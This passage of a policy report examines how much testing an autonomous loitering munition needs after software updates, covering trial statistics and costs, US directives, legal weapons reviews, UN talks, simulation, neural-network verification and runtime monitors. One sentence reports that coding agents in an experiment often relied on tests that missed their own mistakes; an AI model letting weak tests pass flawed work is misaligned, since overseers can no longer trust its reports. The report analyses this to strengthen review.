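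Other recent methods also run samples, whereas older ones traced code. *CASPER* (2026) divides the tests for a system built on a language model into groups, runs some tests from each group on the changed model, and uses the shift in the failure rate to decide which groups the change affected. *RiskBlend* (2026) ranks the tests for a retrained model by risk, but its evaluation covers tables of social, medical and financial data, not image classifiers.

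### Flying both releases on the same missions

Comparing the old and new releases helps testers find negative flips, and it can also let them reuse earlier test results. The munition's earlier record still applies to the extent that both releases behave alike on identical simulated missions, and nobody has to judge whether each result is correct to make that comparison.

If the March and April releases fly the same 2,995 random missions in a simulator and never differ, the testers can be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than one mission in 1,000. Each difference could be a new failure, so the testers have to add this limit to the March release's failure limit of one in 1,000. The limit for April is therefore two in 1,000, and the testers can be only about 90% confident of it, since either of the two claims could be wrong. Lowering the April limit to 1.1 in 1,000 would require the releases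 to agree on 29,956 missions.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared two versions of a self-driving system in a realistic simulator, and each test took about two minutes. At that speed, 29,956 comparisons would take one simulator 42 days, which is longer than the munition's monthly cycle, although several machines could share the work. The simulator also gave slightly different results from one run to the next, so when a test seemed to show a problem, they ran it two more times and used the middle result.

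The learned part is again the greatest difficulty. After a small change to hand-written code, testers can reasonably hope that the old and new versions will behave identically in thousands of missions. Yousefizadeh and colleagues made their new version just by retraining the old one on newly collected data, and their searches found nearly 2,000 scenes in which the two versions behaved differently. Because the searches were designed to find such scenes, this count doesn't show how often the versions differ in general. But wherever they do differ, people must judge which version was right, so comparing them no longer avoids the need for an oracle.

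### Keeping critical software apart

Another way to reduce testing is to build the software so that most changes cannot affect its critical parts. The Department of Defense recommends this in its guidebook and calls it code isolation. Programmers keep critical software, such as flight control, separate from everything else and develop the two on separate platforms. Only changes to critical software then get a full round of tests, while other changes get a limited one. According to the guidebook, this makes it possible to test most software changes quickly, but isolation takes money and time at the start and works fully only in a modular design.

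For the munition, the non-critical side would hold the maintenance log, the battery-charging display and the menus on the operator's tablet. The tablet's map belongs on the critical side because the operator marks the search area on it. The camera filter, the classifier, the tracker, the attack rules, the monitor, the flight controller and the fuze belong there too. A large share of an autonomous weapon's software is therefore critical, including the classifier, which the maker will probably want to retrain most often as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

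The barrier must also keep one program from delaying another, as well as blocking stray data. If the maintenance log and the tracker run on the same processor, an update that makes log entries longer can delay the tracker, even though neither program reads the other's memory. Someone has to test the barrier itself, and do so again whenever the hardware or operating system underneath it changes.

### The bill for the example munition

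Suppose a live trial costs $50,000, including the munition, the range, the crew and the target vehicles. The figure is invented, but it allows a comparison of several policies for the army's twelve releases a year, on a range that can fly ten trials a day:

| Policy | Trials a year | Cost a year | Days at ten trials a day | What clean trials show (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test one release fully and field no others | 2,995 | $150 million | 300 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
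| Test all twelve fully | 35,940 | $1.8 billion | 3,594 | Below 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Test two fully, ten with 100 trials each | 6,990 | $350 million | 699 | Below 1 in 1,000 for two, below about 3% for ten |
| Test all twelve with 299 trials each | 3,588 | $179 million | 359 | Below 1% for each |

A single campaign takes 300 days, so testers finish with the March release when the maker is about to issue the following January's. Testing each release within its own month would take about a hundred trials a day, which would require ten such ranges. Money alone cannot remove the delay, because even with ten ranges each release would reach the troops only when the next one was ready.

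The third policy cuts the bill by four-fifths, provided that code isolation works and only two releases a year touch critical software. It still requires 19 trials a day, so the army must build or borrow a second range. Each critical release waits ten months for its results if it is tested on a single dedicated range.

The other ten releases get very little testing. A hundred clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, which is thirty times the army's limit. If an update makes the munition fail once in 100 missions, 100 trials have a 37% chance of missing the problem. If it fails once in 500, twice the limit, that chance is 82%. The trials can catch a gross mistake, such as a barrier that doesn't work at all. The claim that these ten releases are as safe as the critical release before them rests on the engineers' analysis, so the army should examine that analysis as carefully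 as it examines the flights.

The calculations also leave out failures. Suppose the munition fails on average once in 2,000 missions, half the rate the army allows. If the army repairs the software and restarts the count after every failure, and the repairs don't change the failure rate, it should expect to fly about 6,900 missions before it completes 2,995 in a row without a failure. Testing one release would then cost about $350 million.

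Inherited evidence would reduce the cost of retesting only slightly. If 1,000 old trials replaced 120 new ones after a software update, as they did after the change of season, the 2,995 March trials would replace at most about 360 April trials, saving $18 million out of $150 million. Change impact analysis could save $135 million in the jamming example, but nothing after a retraining.

Zhao suggests light monitoring most of the time for services built on language models, and a full campaign after an important change, because repeating such an expensive campaign for every release is impractical. The third policy in the table is similar. But unlike a service that answers requests all day, a munition stays in storage until someone fires it, so light monitoring does not suit it.

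Skipping or delaying an update also carries risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which sets out how to argue in writing that a system is safe, says users should weigh the risk of updating against the risk of leaving the system alone, since a known flaw may be more dangerous than a hurried repair. It also says engineers should revise, review and reissue the whole argument after each design change, which adds work even when the army runs few new trials.

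### What real trials cost

Most of the published figures come from missile defence, where a trial costs far more than any flight of a small munition. A new American interceptor turned out to have a design problem after production had begun. Congress's auditors reported that the cost of the flight tests to confirm its capability had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to Defense Daily's account of a report on the 2011 fiscal year. The fault was in the missile's design and not necessarily in its software, but the tests had the same purpose as those after a software update, which is to show that a changed weapon does what it should.

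Even the people who pay for such tests may not know the cost in advance. Defense News' *Several of the Missile Defense Agency's cost estimates are inaccurate, says watchdog* (2022) reported that the agency estimated $2 million for the contractor's engineering work on one test of THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The agency had based that estimate on two earlier tests, but their records showed more than $20 million for the same work. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2022) found that the agency did not regularly update its flight-test estimates with actual costs.

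At $20 million a trial, 2,995 trials would cost about $60 billion, roughly a third of the $174 billion that the agency had received since 2002. Nobody can test an interceptor that way even once, let alone after each update. If the maker of a cheap munition could fly it without a warhead, recover it and cut the cost of a trial to $5,000, the same 2,995 trials would cost about $15 million, which many weapon programmes could afford. At ten flights a day, they would still take 300 days.

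## What do the rules require after a software change?

After a software update, the main American rules require "appropriate" tests, or forbid a repeat review unless the change is "material". They set no required number of test missions, and officials decide what "appropriate" and "material" mean. An official who faces a 300-day test campaign for a monthly release has a reason to read those words narrowly.

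### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" verification, validation and testing of every change to a weapon after its initial operational test, to make sure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. This requirement applies however the department bought the weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the Pentagon reduced in 2025, directs this work.

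The directive does not define critical safety features. The munition's fuze and the monitor that keeps it inside the search area would surely count. But if the army leaves the classifier off its list of these features, retraining that makes the munition attack more delivery lorries would not count as degrading one. That reading would be hard to defend, since the directive exists largely to reduce unintended engagements, but the clause does not rule it out.

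The clause on operating states is more exact. An operating state is a value or set of values that reflects the system's status. The munition might have five: climbing, searching, tracking, diving and breaking off. A state transition matrix records which states can lead to which others. Five states allow at most 20 moves between states, and the designers would forbid some of them, such as going straight from searching to diving. If an update adds a sixth state, such as descending disarmed when the battery runs low, the maximum rises to 30. Testers must then examine the new state with "tailored" tests, and they may have to run a new operational test of the whole weapon because the matrix has changed.

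This works well for hand-written functions. It could catch the conflict between a munition's low-battery descent and its climb during jamming, because each function adds a state and testers would have to ask how one state leads to the other.

Retraining a classifier usually adds no new operating state. The munition still searches, tracks and dives, and it can switch between these states in the same ways, but different vehicles may now trigger the dive. The directive's most precise clause therefore misses the kind of change that is hardest to contain. The definition is loose enough that testers could instead count the classifier's millions of stored numbers as part of the system's status, but then every retraining would create a new operating state.

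Another clause requires the armed service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing. If the enemy starts parking trucks beside markets, the army may have to test the munition again even though its software is the same. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements, but the directive doesn't define that confidence with a number. It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so its drafters evidently knew that such figures were missing.

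### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 directive loosened the 2012 clause on re-testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) fairly judged that the directive as a whole did not radically change the 2012 version, and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise found more clarity than substantial change. Under the 2012 wording, however, any change after the initial operational test had to undergo verification, validation and testing, and testers had to run a regression test on the software. The 2023 version added the word "appropriate" and replaced the regression test with the department's "best-available" methods. It also put the whole clause under the test director's instructions. In 2012, the director had discretion only over the new operational test of the whole weapon.

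The new wording is defensible because a regression test cannot show how a new function behaves, and the 2023 directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. A good test team could do more under this directive than the old one required, but the wording also allows a hurried team to do less.

### Fast fixes and slow tests

The same directive requires tests of a weapon that uses AI to confirm that its makers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Before the weapon enters service, they must also have shown that they can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive doesn't specify how fast that is.

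The demand for speed makes sense, since an army that discovers its munition attacks ambulances will want to correct it quickly. But the army also has to test the correction, because it is another software change. If the maker retrained the classifier in a week, the full test campaign would still take another 300 days. A weapon can therefore pass the reprogramming test easily and still be unusable for most of a year.

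Strictly, the two requirements do not contradict each other. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The army could therefore ground the munition until it had tested the repair. But in a war the army might have no replacement, and commanders would then press for a shorter test. The word "appropriate" would allow the test director to agree. A more useful reprogramming test would time the whole process, from the discovery of the fault until testers have enough evidence to approve the repair.

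### When a changed weapon needs new approval

Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before, putting it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

Whether a software change needs new approval depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first one. If they approved a munition to attack one model of truck over open farmland, adding a second model could require new approval, whereas approval to attack "military vehicles" could let the maker add tanks and artillery tractors without it. A working group of officials can advise on whether a particular weapon needs a review.

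Some weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, including defensive weapons that a person supervises and that attack only objects, such as a gun that protects a ship from missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the section on testing, so even a weapon exempted from these approvals must be tested after a change.

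### Has the directive been replaced?

A senior official told the Senate in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. In June, President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's growing abilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

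No replacement for the 2023 directive had become widely known by early December. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon sometimes changes its policies quietly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The 2023 directive is the latest version outsiders can examine, but its revision may drop the re-testing clauses.

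### Testing inside the delivery pipeline

The Department of War's September instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), ties operational evaluations to automated software delivery. It applies to nearly all the department's software, from office systems to weapons, but exempts early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or use. The test director must require testers to plan early, observe development and accept evidence they did not collect themselves, including validated results from automated tests, performance data and records from systems already in use.

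The evidence must have "sufficient operational fidelity", meaning it must resemble real use closely enough, but the instruction sets no measure for this. For the munition, a tester could reject a million simulated flights because the simulator renders mud poorly, or accept them to meet a release deadline. The argument is then about how good the simulator is rather than how many flights the army needs, and few people outside the programme can judge the simulator.

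The instruction also contains safeguards. The maker and the government can gather data from the same test, but they must evaluate it separately for developmental and operational purposes. The branches must continuously assess what the software can do and use that evidence when they decide whether to field it. They must still hold periodic, independent government tests of cyber security, even if automated tools test it continuously. The instruction refers testers to a Department of Defense manual, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), for the details of operational testing. The manual replaced 2010 guidelines for information and business systems.

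Code written by AI counts as "unverified input", and the developers who use it remain fully accountable for it. The code, and any automated tests written by AI, must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as handwritten code, including a search for subtle bugs. Reviewing the automated tests matters because the coding agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment often relied on tests that missed the agents' mistakes.

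A person must review and approve any AI-written change to functions critical to security or safety. For other code, the branches decide how much human review the risk justifies. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but someone must first decide which functions are critical. If someone labels the munition's maintenance log non-critical, an AI agent can lengthen the log's entries, and so delay the tracker, without the mandatory review.

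Retrained classifiers fall under a different clause, on reliable AI. The branches must define measurable benchmarks for each AI function, check before deployment that the function meets them, and keep monitoring it in use. The choice of benchmark can matter more than the requirement to have one, because the benchmark could be an average. The retrained classifier that could miss 200 more ambulances than the old one would meet a benchmark of 95% overall, but would fail one that also set a limit on missed ambulances.

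### Counter-drone weapons and the "material change"

On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons and other equipment against drones. The memorandum bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

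It is reasonable not to repeat identical work. If the Army has established that a drone-catching net gun is safe to store and fire, the Navy learns little from checking the same gun again. It is less clear whether a weapon still has the same configuration after a monthly software release. Officials will probably treat minor updates as covered by the old review, because the exception for material changes would be almost pointless if every change, however small, created a new configuration. On a strict reading, though, the ban would not apply to updated weapons at all, since engineers normally treat the software version as part of the configuration.

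The exception applies only if the change is material and also creates a new risk. Suppose an automatic gun that shoots down drones mistakes a bird for a drone once in 1,000 engagements, and an update raises that to once in 100. The reviewers already knew about this risk, so an official could argue that the update made it ten times as likely but did not create a new one. Counting a much larger risk as a new one is safer and just as natural a reading. The wording of the press release allows either reading.

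Nobody can tell from the code alone whether retraining has created a new risk, so testers have to look for one before they know whether the rule allows another safety review. The memorandum bars repeat safety reviews but not tests, so the services can still run their regression tests and use the results to justify a review. A service that skips those tests will have no evidence of a new risk, and so no grounds for another review.

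The memorandum also makes rejecting a request more work than approving it. Reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Approvers are to use approvals and test results from other services, and to grant interim approval where tests indicate low or manageable risk (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). If nobody answers within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

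None of this forces an official to approve a dangerous weapon, and the department states that the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. But an official who is unsure whether a change is material has a reason to decide that it isn't. Drones are also a danger to bases, and a system can't protect a base while it is in storage awaiting approval. The rule seems much better suited to nets, jammers and other equipment whose behaviour hardly changes between releases than to a gun with a learned classifier.

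Many armed counter-drone systems would also be exempt from the directive's senior approvals, because a crew supervises them while they defend a base against machines. That leaves more of the checking to the safety review, the legal review and the tests. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated November 5, changed the route for legal reviews but kept the emphasis on speed. The corrected copy also dropped a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular government lawyer, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

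### When does an update make a weapon new?

Article 36 requires a review of a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, but it doesn't define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, interpreted the word broadly in a non-binding 2006 guide to these reviews. It included existing weapons whose function a state alters and weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review.

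The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous weapons. Read literally, this covers even correcting a spelling mistake in the maintenance log. Reviewing such a change would benefit nobody, so someone has to decide which modifications are large enough to need review, and the directive sets no minimum size.

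One possible rule is that a software change needs a new review if it could alter the answer to the legal question. In a weapons review, lawyers ask whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, for example because nobody can aim it at a military target. Retraining can change the facts on which their answer rested, even if teaching the munition to recognise muddy trucks doesn't seem to raise a new legal question. If they approved the munition because it attacked the wrong vehicle in fewer than one mission in 1,000, and the retraining raises that to five in 1,000, the reason for their approval no longer holds.

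The example munition shows how the thresholds differ. These are plausible readings, and officials could reach others:

| Change in the April release | New tests under the directive | New senior approval | New weapons review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a spelling mistake in the log | Almost none | No | No |
| Adds a slower haze filter | Yes, amount open | Probably not | Probably not |
| Retrains the classifier on muddy trucks | Yes, amount open | Depends on the first approval | Disputed |
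| Adds buses that carry soldiers as targets | Yes, possibly of the whole weapon | Very probably | Yes |

The last change is easy to classify because the army has deliberately changed what the weapon is for. The two in the middle are harder because a filter or a retraining can unintentionally change which vehicles the munition attacks, and only tests can reveal that. A workable rule would be to run the tests first and reopen the legal review whenever the results fall outside the limits the lawyers relied on. The lawyers would have to write those limits down in terms a tester can measure.

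Such a rule depends on lawyers and engineers working together, which Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson, an Australian military lawyer, proposed in *New capabilities in warfare* (2012). They wanted developers to know the relevant law, and lawyers to understand how troops would use a weapon well enough to turn its technical weaknesses into instructions for its use. For instance, a lawyer might approve the March release only for open country because testers had found that it made mistakes near markets. After an update, the lawyer would need to know whether the munition still worked in open country and whether the restriction still covered its weaknesses.

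Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad conclude in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) that legal review becomes much more complicated when a weapon keeps learning after it is fielded. With an ordinary update, the maker issues a release, so everyone knows when the weapon changed. But if a hundred reusable armed drones each learn from their own missions, the army may have a hundred different weapons after a week, and lawyers will have reviewed none of them in its current form.

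An army could switch off a weapon's learning before fielding it, collect the data at a base and issue the result as a normal release that it can test. It could also let the weapon learn only within fixed limits, such as adjusting its route but never its list of targets, and ask lawyers to review the limits. The second approach works only if the limits hold whatever the weapon learns. The first appears to fit Directive 3000.09 better. The directive's re-testing clause covers "any further changes to the system", whether a programmer or the weapon made them, so a drone that learned in flight would need testing after every flight, which no army could do.

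### Britain's rules

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so weapons reviews are a treaty obligation there. Its Ministry of Defence also has a general directive on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). The directive covers a system's whole life, from planning through testing to use and maintenance, so the duty to show that the system is dependable continues after troops receive it.

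The British document sets no standard number of trials after an update either. Project teams rate the risk of each use of AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Each main part of the ministry must also have a senior officer responsible for AI. These rules leave about as much discretion as the American word "appropriate", since the amount of new testing depends on the team's own estimate of the risk. However, they make it easier to find out afterwards who accepted that estimate.

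### The United Nations talks

The UN talks have produced less detail on updates than any of these national rules. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One provides for legal reviews of new weapons, in much the same words as Article 36. Under another, states should make risk assessments and precautions part of design, development, testing and deployment. Neither specifies how much a state must test after a change, or when an updated weapon counts as a new one.

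Anews reported that the government experts who met in September 2026 agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. Their final text no longer included references to predictability and reliability, which would have given other states a basis for asking whether a weapon was still as predictable after an update.

For now, the UN talks on autonomous weapons add no new duty to test a weapon after an update. At the treaty's review conference in November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block them. Under the two-year compromise, the experts can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN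 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Under such a ban, retraining could make a lawful weapon unlawful, so an army would need evidence after each update that the weapon was still predictable. The treaty would also have to define "unpredictable". If it left the definition to each state, an army could decide for itself whether 100 trials without a failure were enough or whether it needed 2,995.

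## Can simulation, mathematical proof or built-in limits replace live tests?

An army that cannot fly 2,995 live missions for every release must get some of its evidence in other ways. It can fly the munition in a simulator, prove mathematically that the software obeys certain rules, or build in limits that the rest of the software cannot override. Each method can replace many live tests but not all of them, mainly because none can show by itself that the munition distinguishes an army truck from a bus over real farmland.

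### Simulation

A simulator draws the image the munition's camera would capture. The munition's software classifies the vehicles in it and steers, then the simulator moves the munition and draws the next image. The Department of Defense advises testers to run the weapon's actual software in this loop when practical, because a simplified copy may lack the fault they are looking for.

Simulated missions are cheap but not always fast. According to the department's guidebook, some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation makes the results less realistic. If a ten-minute mission must run in real time, one computer can complete 144 missions a day. It would take about three weeks to run 2,995 missions and 19 years to run a million, though a thousand computers could run the million in about a week.

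Simulation is most useful for finding faults. A search program can start from a mission that the munition handles well, change the sun or the traffic slightly, keep the changes that push a bus's score closer to the attack threshold, and repeat thousands of times. Ellis and colleagues mention one program of this general kind, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. If the search finds a bus that the munition attacks, testers can park a similar bus on the range and check the result with a few flights, but they have no equally easy way to check a million simulated successes.

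Testers can also mix real and simulated parts in one trial, which the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real equipment, "virtual" means simulated equipment that real people operate, and "constructive" means simulated equipment with simulated people. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes a trial in which an American jet drone fired a real AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. Such a trial can show that the missile leaves the weapons bay safely, but not that it would hit a real aircraft.

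To validate a simulator, testers fly a live mission, recreate its weather, vehicles and route in the simulator, and compare the results. If they do this for 50 missions and the munition succeeds every time in both, they can be 95% confident that the simulator gives the wrong result in fewer than 5.8% of similar missions. A million more simulated successes would hardly improve on that, because the munition could still fail in reality wherever the simulator is wrong. The 50 live flights alone would have put the same 5.8% limit on the munition's failure rate. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 this way would take 2,995 matching live flights, as many as the army would need without the simulator.

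That calculation leaves out what engineers know about why the simulator works. If it predicts a dive correctly at 40 and 60 metres a second, the laws of motion give them good reason to trust it at 50. They have no similar laws to rely on for pictures. Suppose the simulator shows mud as a flat brown, while real mud shines when wet. The two match on a dry range, but in a wet November the shine may change the truck score. The guidebook calls such differences the "reality gap" and warns against relying too much on simulated results.

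After an update, repeating the simulated missions takes only computer time. Whether the earlier validation still holds depends on the change. A correction to the maintenance log would not affect it, but a retrained classifier may respond to the shine on the mud, which the old one ignored. The army would then have to repeat at least some of the comparison flights. The guidebook also tells testers to keep updating the simulator's models as the weapon and its surroundings change, and those updates can cause regressions in the simulator itself.

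### Mathematical proof

Formal verification means proving that a system obeys a rule for every input and state that a mathematical model of it allows. For hand-written rules, engineers often use model checking, in which a program checks every state the model can reach. If the munition has five operating states and ten yes-or-no conditions, it has at most 5,120 combinations, and a computer can check almost instantly that none of them leads straight from searching to diving. Static analysis examines code without running it and can find two parts of a program that might write to the same memory at once.

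Learned software needs a different approach because its inputs vary continuously. The earlier classifier, which rates a vehicle's cargo bed and its greenness from 0 to 1, can be built as a network with two units. The first computes 2 × bed − green and the second computes bed − green, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The truck score is the first unit's output minus the second's, and the munition may attack if the score is above 0.5.

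The army wants proof that no white van can reach that score. It describes white vans as having a bed rating between 0.1 and 0.3 and a green rating between 0 and 0.05. The verification program carries these ranges through the arithmetic in place of single numbers:

| | Bed 0.1 to 0.3 | Bed 0.1 to 0.2 | Bed 0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Second unit | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.30 |
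| Truck score | −0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.45 |

The upper bound on the score in the first column is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is above the attack threshold of 0.5, so the proof fails. But that sum combines a bed rating of 0.3 in the first unit with one close to 0.1 in the second, and no van can have both. When the program splits the range in two, the upper bound for each half is below 0.5. This proves that no van in the range can trigger an attack, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

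Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. If a unit might be zero or positive, the program may have to consider both cases, so 300 such units could give up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Good tools avoid nearly all of these cases.

Developers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven submitted tools in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 problems included these networks:

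| Network | Parameters (stored numbers) | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| Mid-sized image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes |
| VGG-16, an older large classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

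The table shows the network sizes that the tools attempt, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it. The largest network has not grown since 2022, when VGG-16 was added. Transformers, which many current image classifiers use, are particularly hard to verify. For that reason, the team that supplied the two transformers in the table made them shallow and narrow, and these models label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

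Even a proof tool that could handle any network would need a written rule to check the network against. For the aircraft warnings, engineers can write rules in terms of the other aircraft's position and speed. A rule for "this is a military truck" would have to state, for every possible picture, whether it shows one, and makers train classifiers because nobody can write such a rule.

The tools therefore prove weaker claims, such as that a photograph of a truck keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than one part in 255. A second photograph of the same truck from a slightly different angle differs by much more than that, so the proof does not cover it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar obstacle, that engineers could not yet turn written safety standards into specifications that tools could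 check. AI has since made the tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent two months using an AI coding agent to write the tool that came second in 2026, but someone still has to state what it should prove.

Some researchers define realistic images as those a second network can generate. In one of the competition's problems, a generator produces a camera image from four numbers: an aircraft's position on a taxiway, its heading, and two values for the surroundings. The tools check the steering network over ranges of those numbers. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but someone must still show that real camera images resemble them, as with a simulator.

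Verification tools can also contain bugs, and some of the competition's problems are designed to expose them. Ladner and colleagues add that many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A proof can therefore be wrong about an input very close to the threshold.

A proof about a classifier applies to only one set of weights, so retraining invalidates every earlier proof. Software can attempt the proofs again automatically, and with a limit of 100 seconds per picture, one machine can process 200 pictures in less than six hours. But the tool may fail to prove for the April release what it proved for the March one, and engineers then have to find out whether the new classifier is worse or just harder to analyse. Proofs about hand-written rules usually take little computer time, but people must extend the formal model and the specification whenever they add a function.

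### Built-in limits

Runtime assurance needs a monitor that measures how close the weapon is to a limit, a rule for when to override the complex software, and a fallback that is safe whatever that software was doing.

Suppose the army wants to keep the munition inside its search area. The monitor reads the munition's position and speed ten times a second and calculates how much room the munition needs to turn back. At 50 metres a second, a three-second turn needs 150 metres. Engineers add 20 metres for errors in the position and 5 for the tenth of a second between readings. The switching rule gives control to the fallback whenever the boundary is less than 175 metres away. The fallback turns the munition towards the centre or, if that fails, disarms the warhead and ends the flight.

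A wide margin makes the weapon less useful. In a search area one kilometre square, a 175-metre margin on each side leaves the munition only 42% of the area to fly over. A rule that also depended on the munition's direction would free more space but would be harder to test. The Department of Defense lists the choice of safety boundary among the method's main difficulties.

The X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight software, has had "safety trips" since the late 1990s. They monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental software, steady the aircraft and transfer control to a human safety pilot, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site.

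A monitor can enforce "stay inside this area" because the munition can measure its position and compare it with a line on a map. No sensor measures whether a target is lawful, so to enforce "attack only lawful targets", the monitor would have to recognise a truck, notice children climbing out of it and judge whether a bus full of soldiers may be attacked. If engineers had a simple, trusted program that could do this, they would use it instead of the classifier.

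Developers can add crude limits, such as a wide no-strike zone around each hospital on a list, or a rule that two different classifiers must agree on a target. These limits reduce the harm, but the weapon could still attack a delivery lorry elsewhere in the search area.

Some weapons also lack a safe fallback. If a loitering munition breaks off an attack, the people below are usually safer, but a ship's crew may die if its gun stops firing at an incoming missile.

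The monitor saves the most work after an update. If the maker retrains the classifier and leaves the monitor alone, the earlier tests of the monitor still count, as long as the new classifier does not delay it and the munition flies as before. A heavier battery could lengthen the munition's turn from three seconds to four. The munition would then need 225 metres, and a monitor that still allowed 175 would act too late.

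### Continuous automated testing

In continuous testing, every change to the software triggers tests, starting with the cheapest. For the munition, a server might check the code without running it, then test single components, then run simulated missions overnight. After that, it could run the software on the real flight computer with simulated inputs, which the guidebook calls hardware-in-the-loop testing. This stage can reveal that a new haze filter is too slow for the munition's processor. A failure at any stage blocks the change while the programmer still remembers making it.

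Civilian industries have used this approach for years. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write in *Software-Defined Defence* that such methods are proven in carmaking, space and energy but still need trials under hostile conditions and military certification. They propose a demonstration between 2027 and 2029 of incremental certification, in which approval keeps pace with changes. Their institute, fortiss, offers tools for this work, so the timetable is more likely to be optimistic than cautious.

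Makers can also tune their software to a fixed set of tests, often without meaning to. If the set contains 300 missions, a release that fails once in 100 real missions has a 4.9% chance of passing all of them. If the maker tries 20 such releases, and each fails on different missions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951^20, or 63%. Passing all 300 missions would normally support 95% confidence that a release fails less than once in 100 missions. It no longer does when the maker keeps trying releases until one passes, because that release may be no better than the others.

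Repairing each failure directly has a similar effect. If the munition fails on a picture of a muddy truck and the maker adds that picture to the training data, the new classifier may pass because it has learned that one picture, without getting any better at recognising muddy trucks. The guidebook advises testers to keep test data separate from training data and to renew it regularly. Government testers could draw new missions for each release and never show them to the maker.

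The tests rerun automatically after each update, but people have to keep them correct. If the army adds troop-carrying buses to the target list, the team must review every old test that required the munition to spare all buses. For each failed test, someone must decide whether the software or the test is wrong, and a hurried team can blame an outdated test for a fault the update introduced.

### The X-62A and the drones that followed

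Engineers gave AI software control of the X-62A in late 2022, and by September 2023 the aircraft was flying mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 4,800 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could swap the autonomy software in minutes, so in several cases pilots completed tests for two research programmes within hours of each other.

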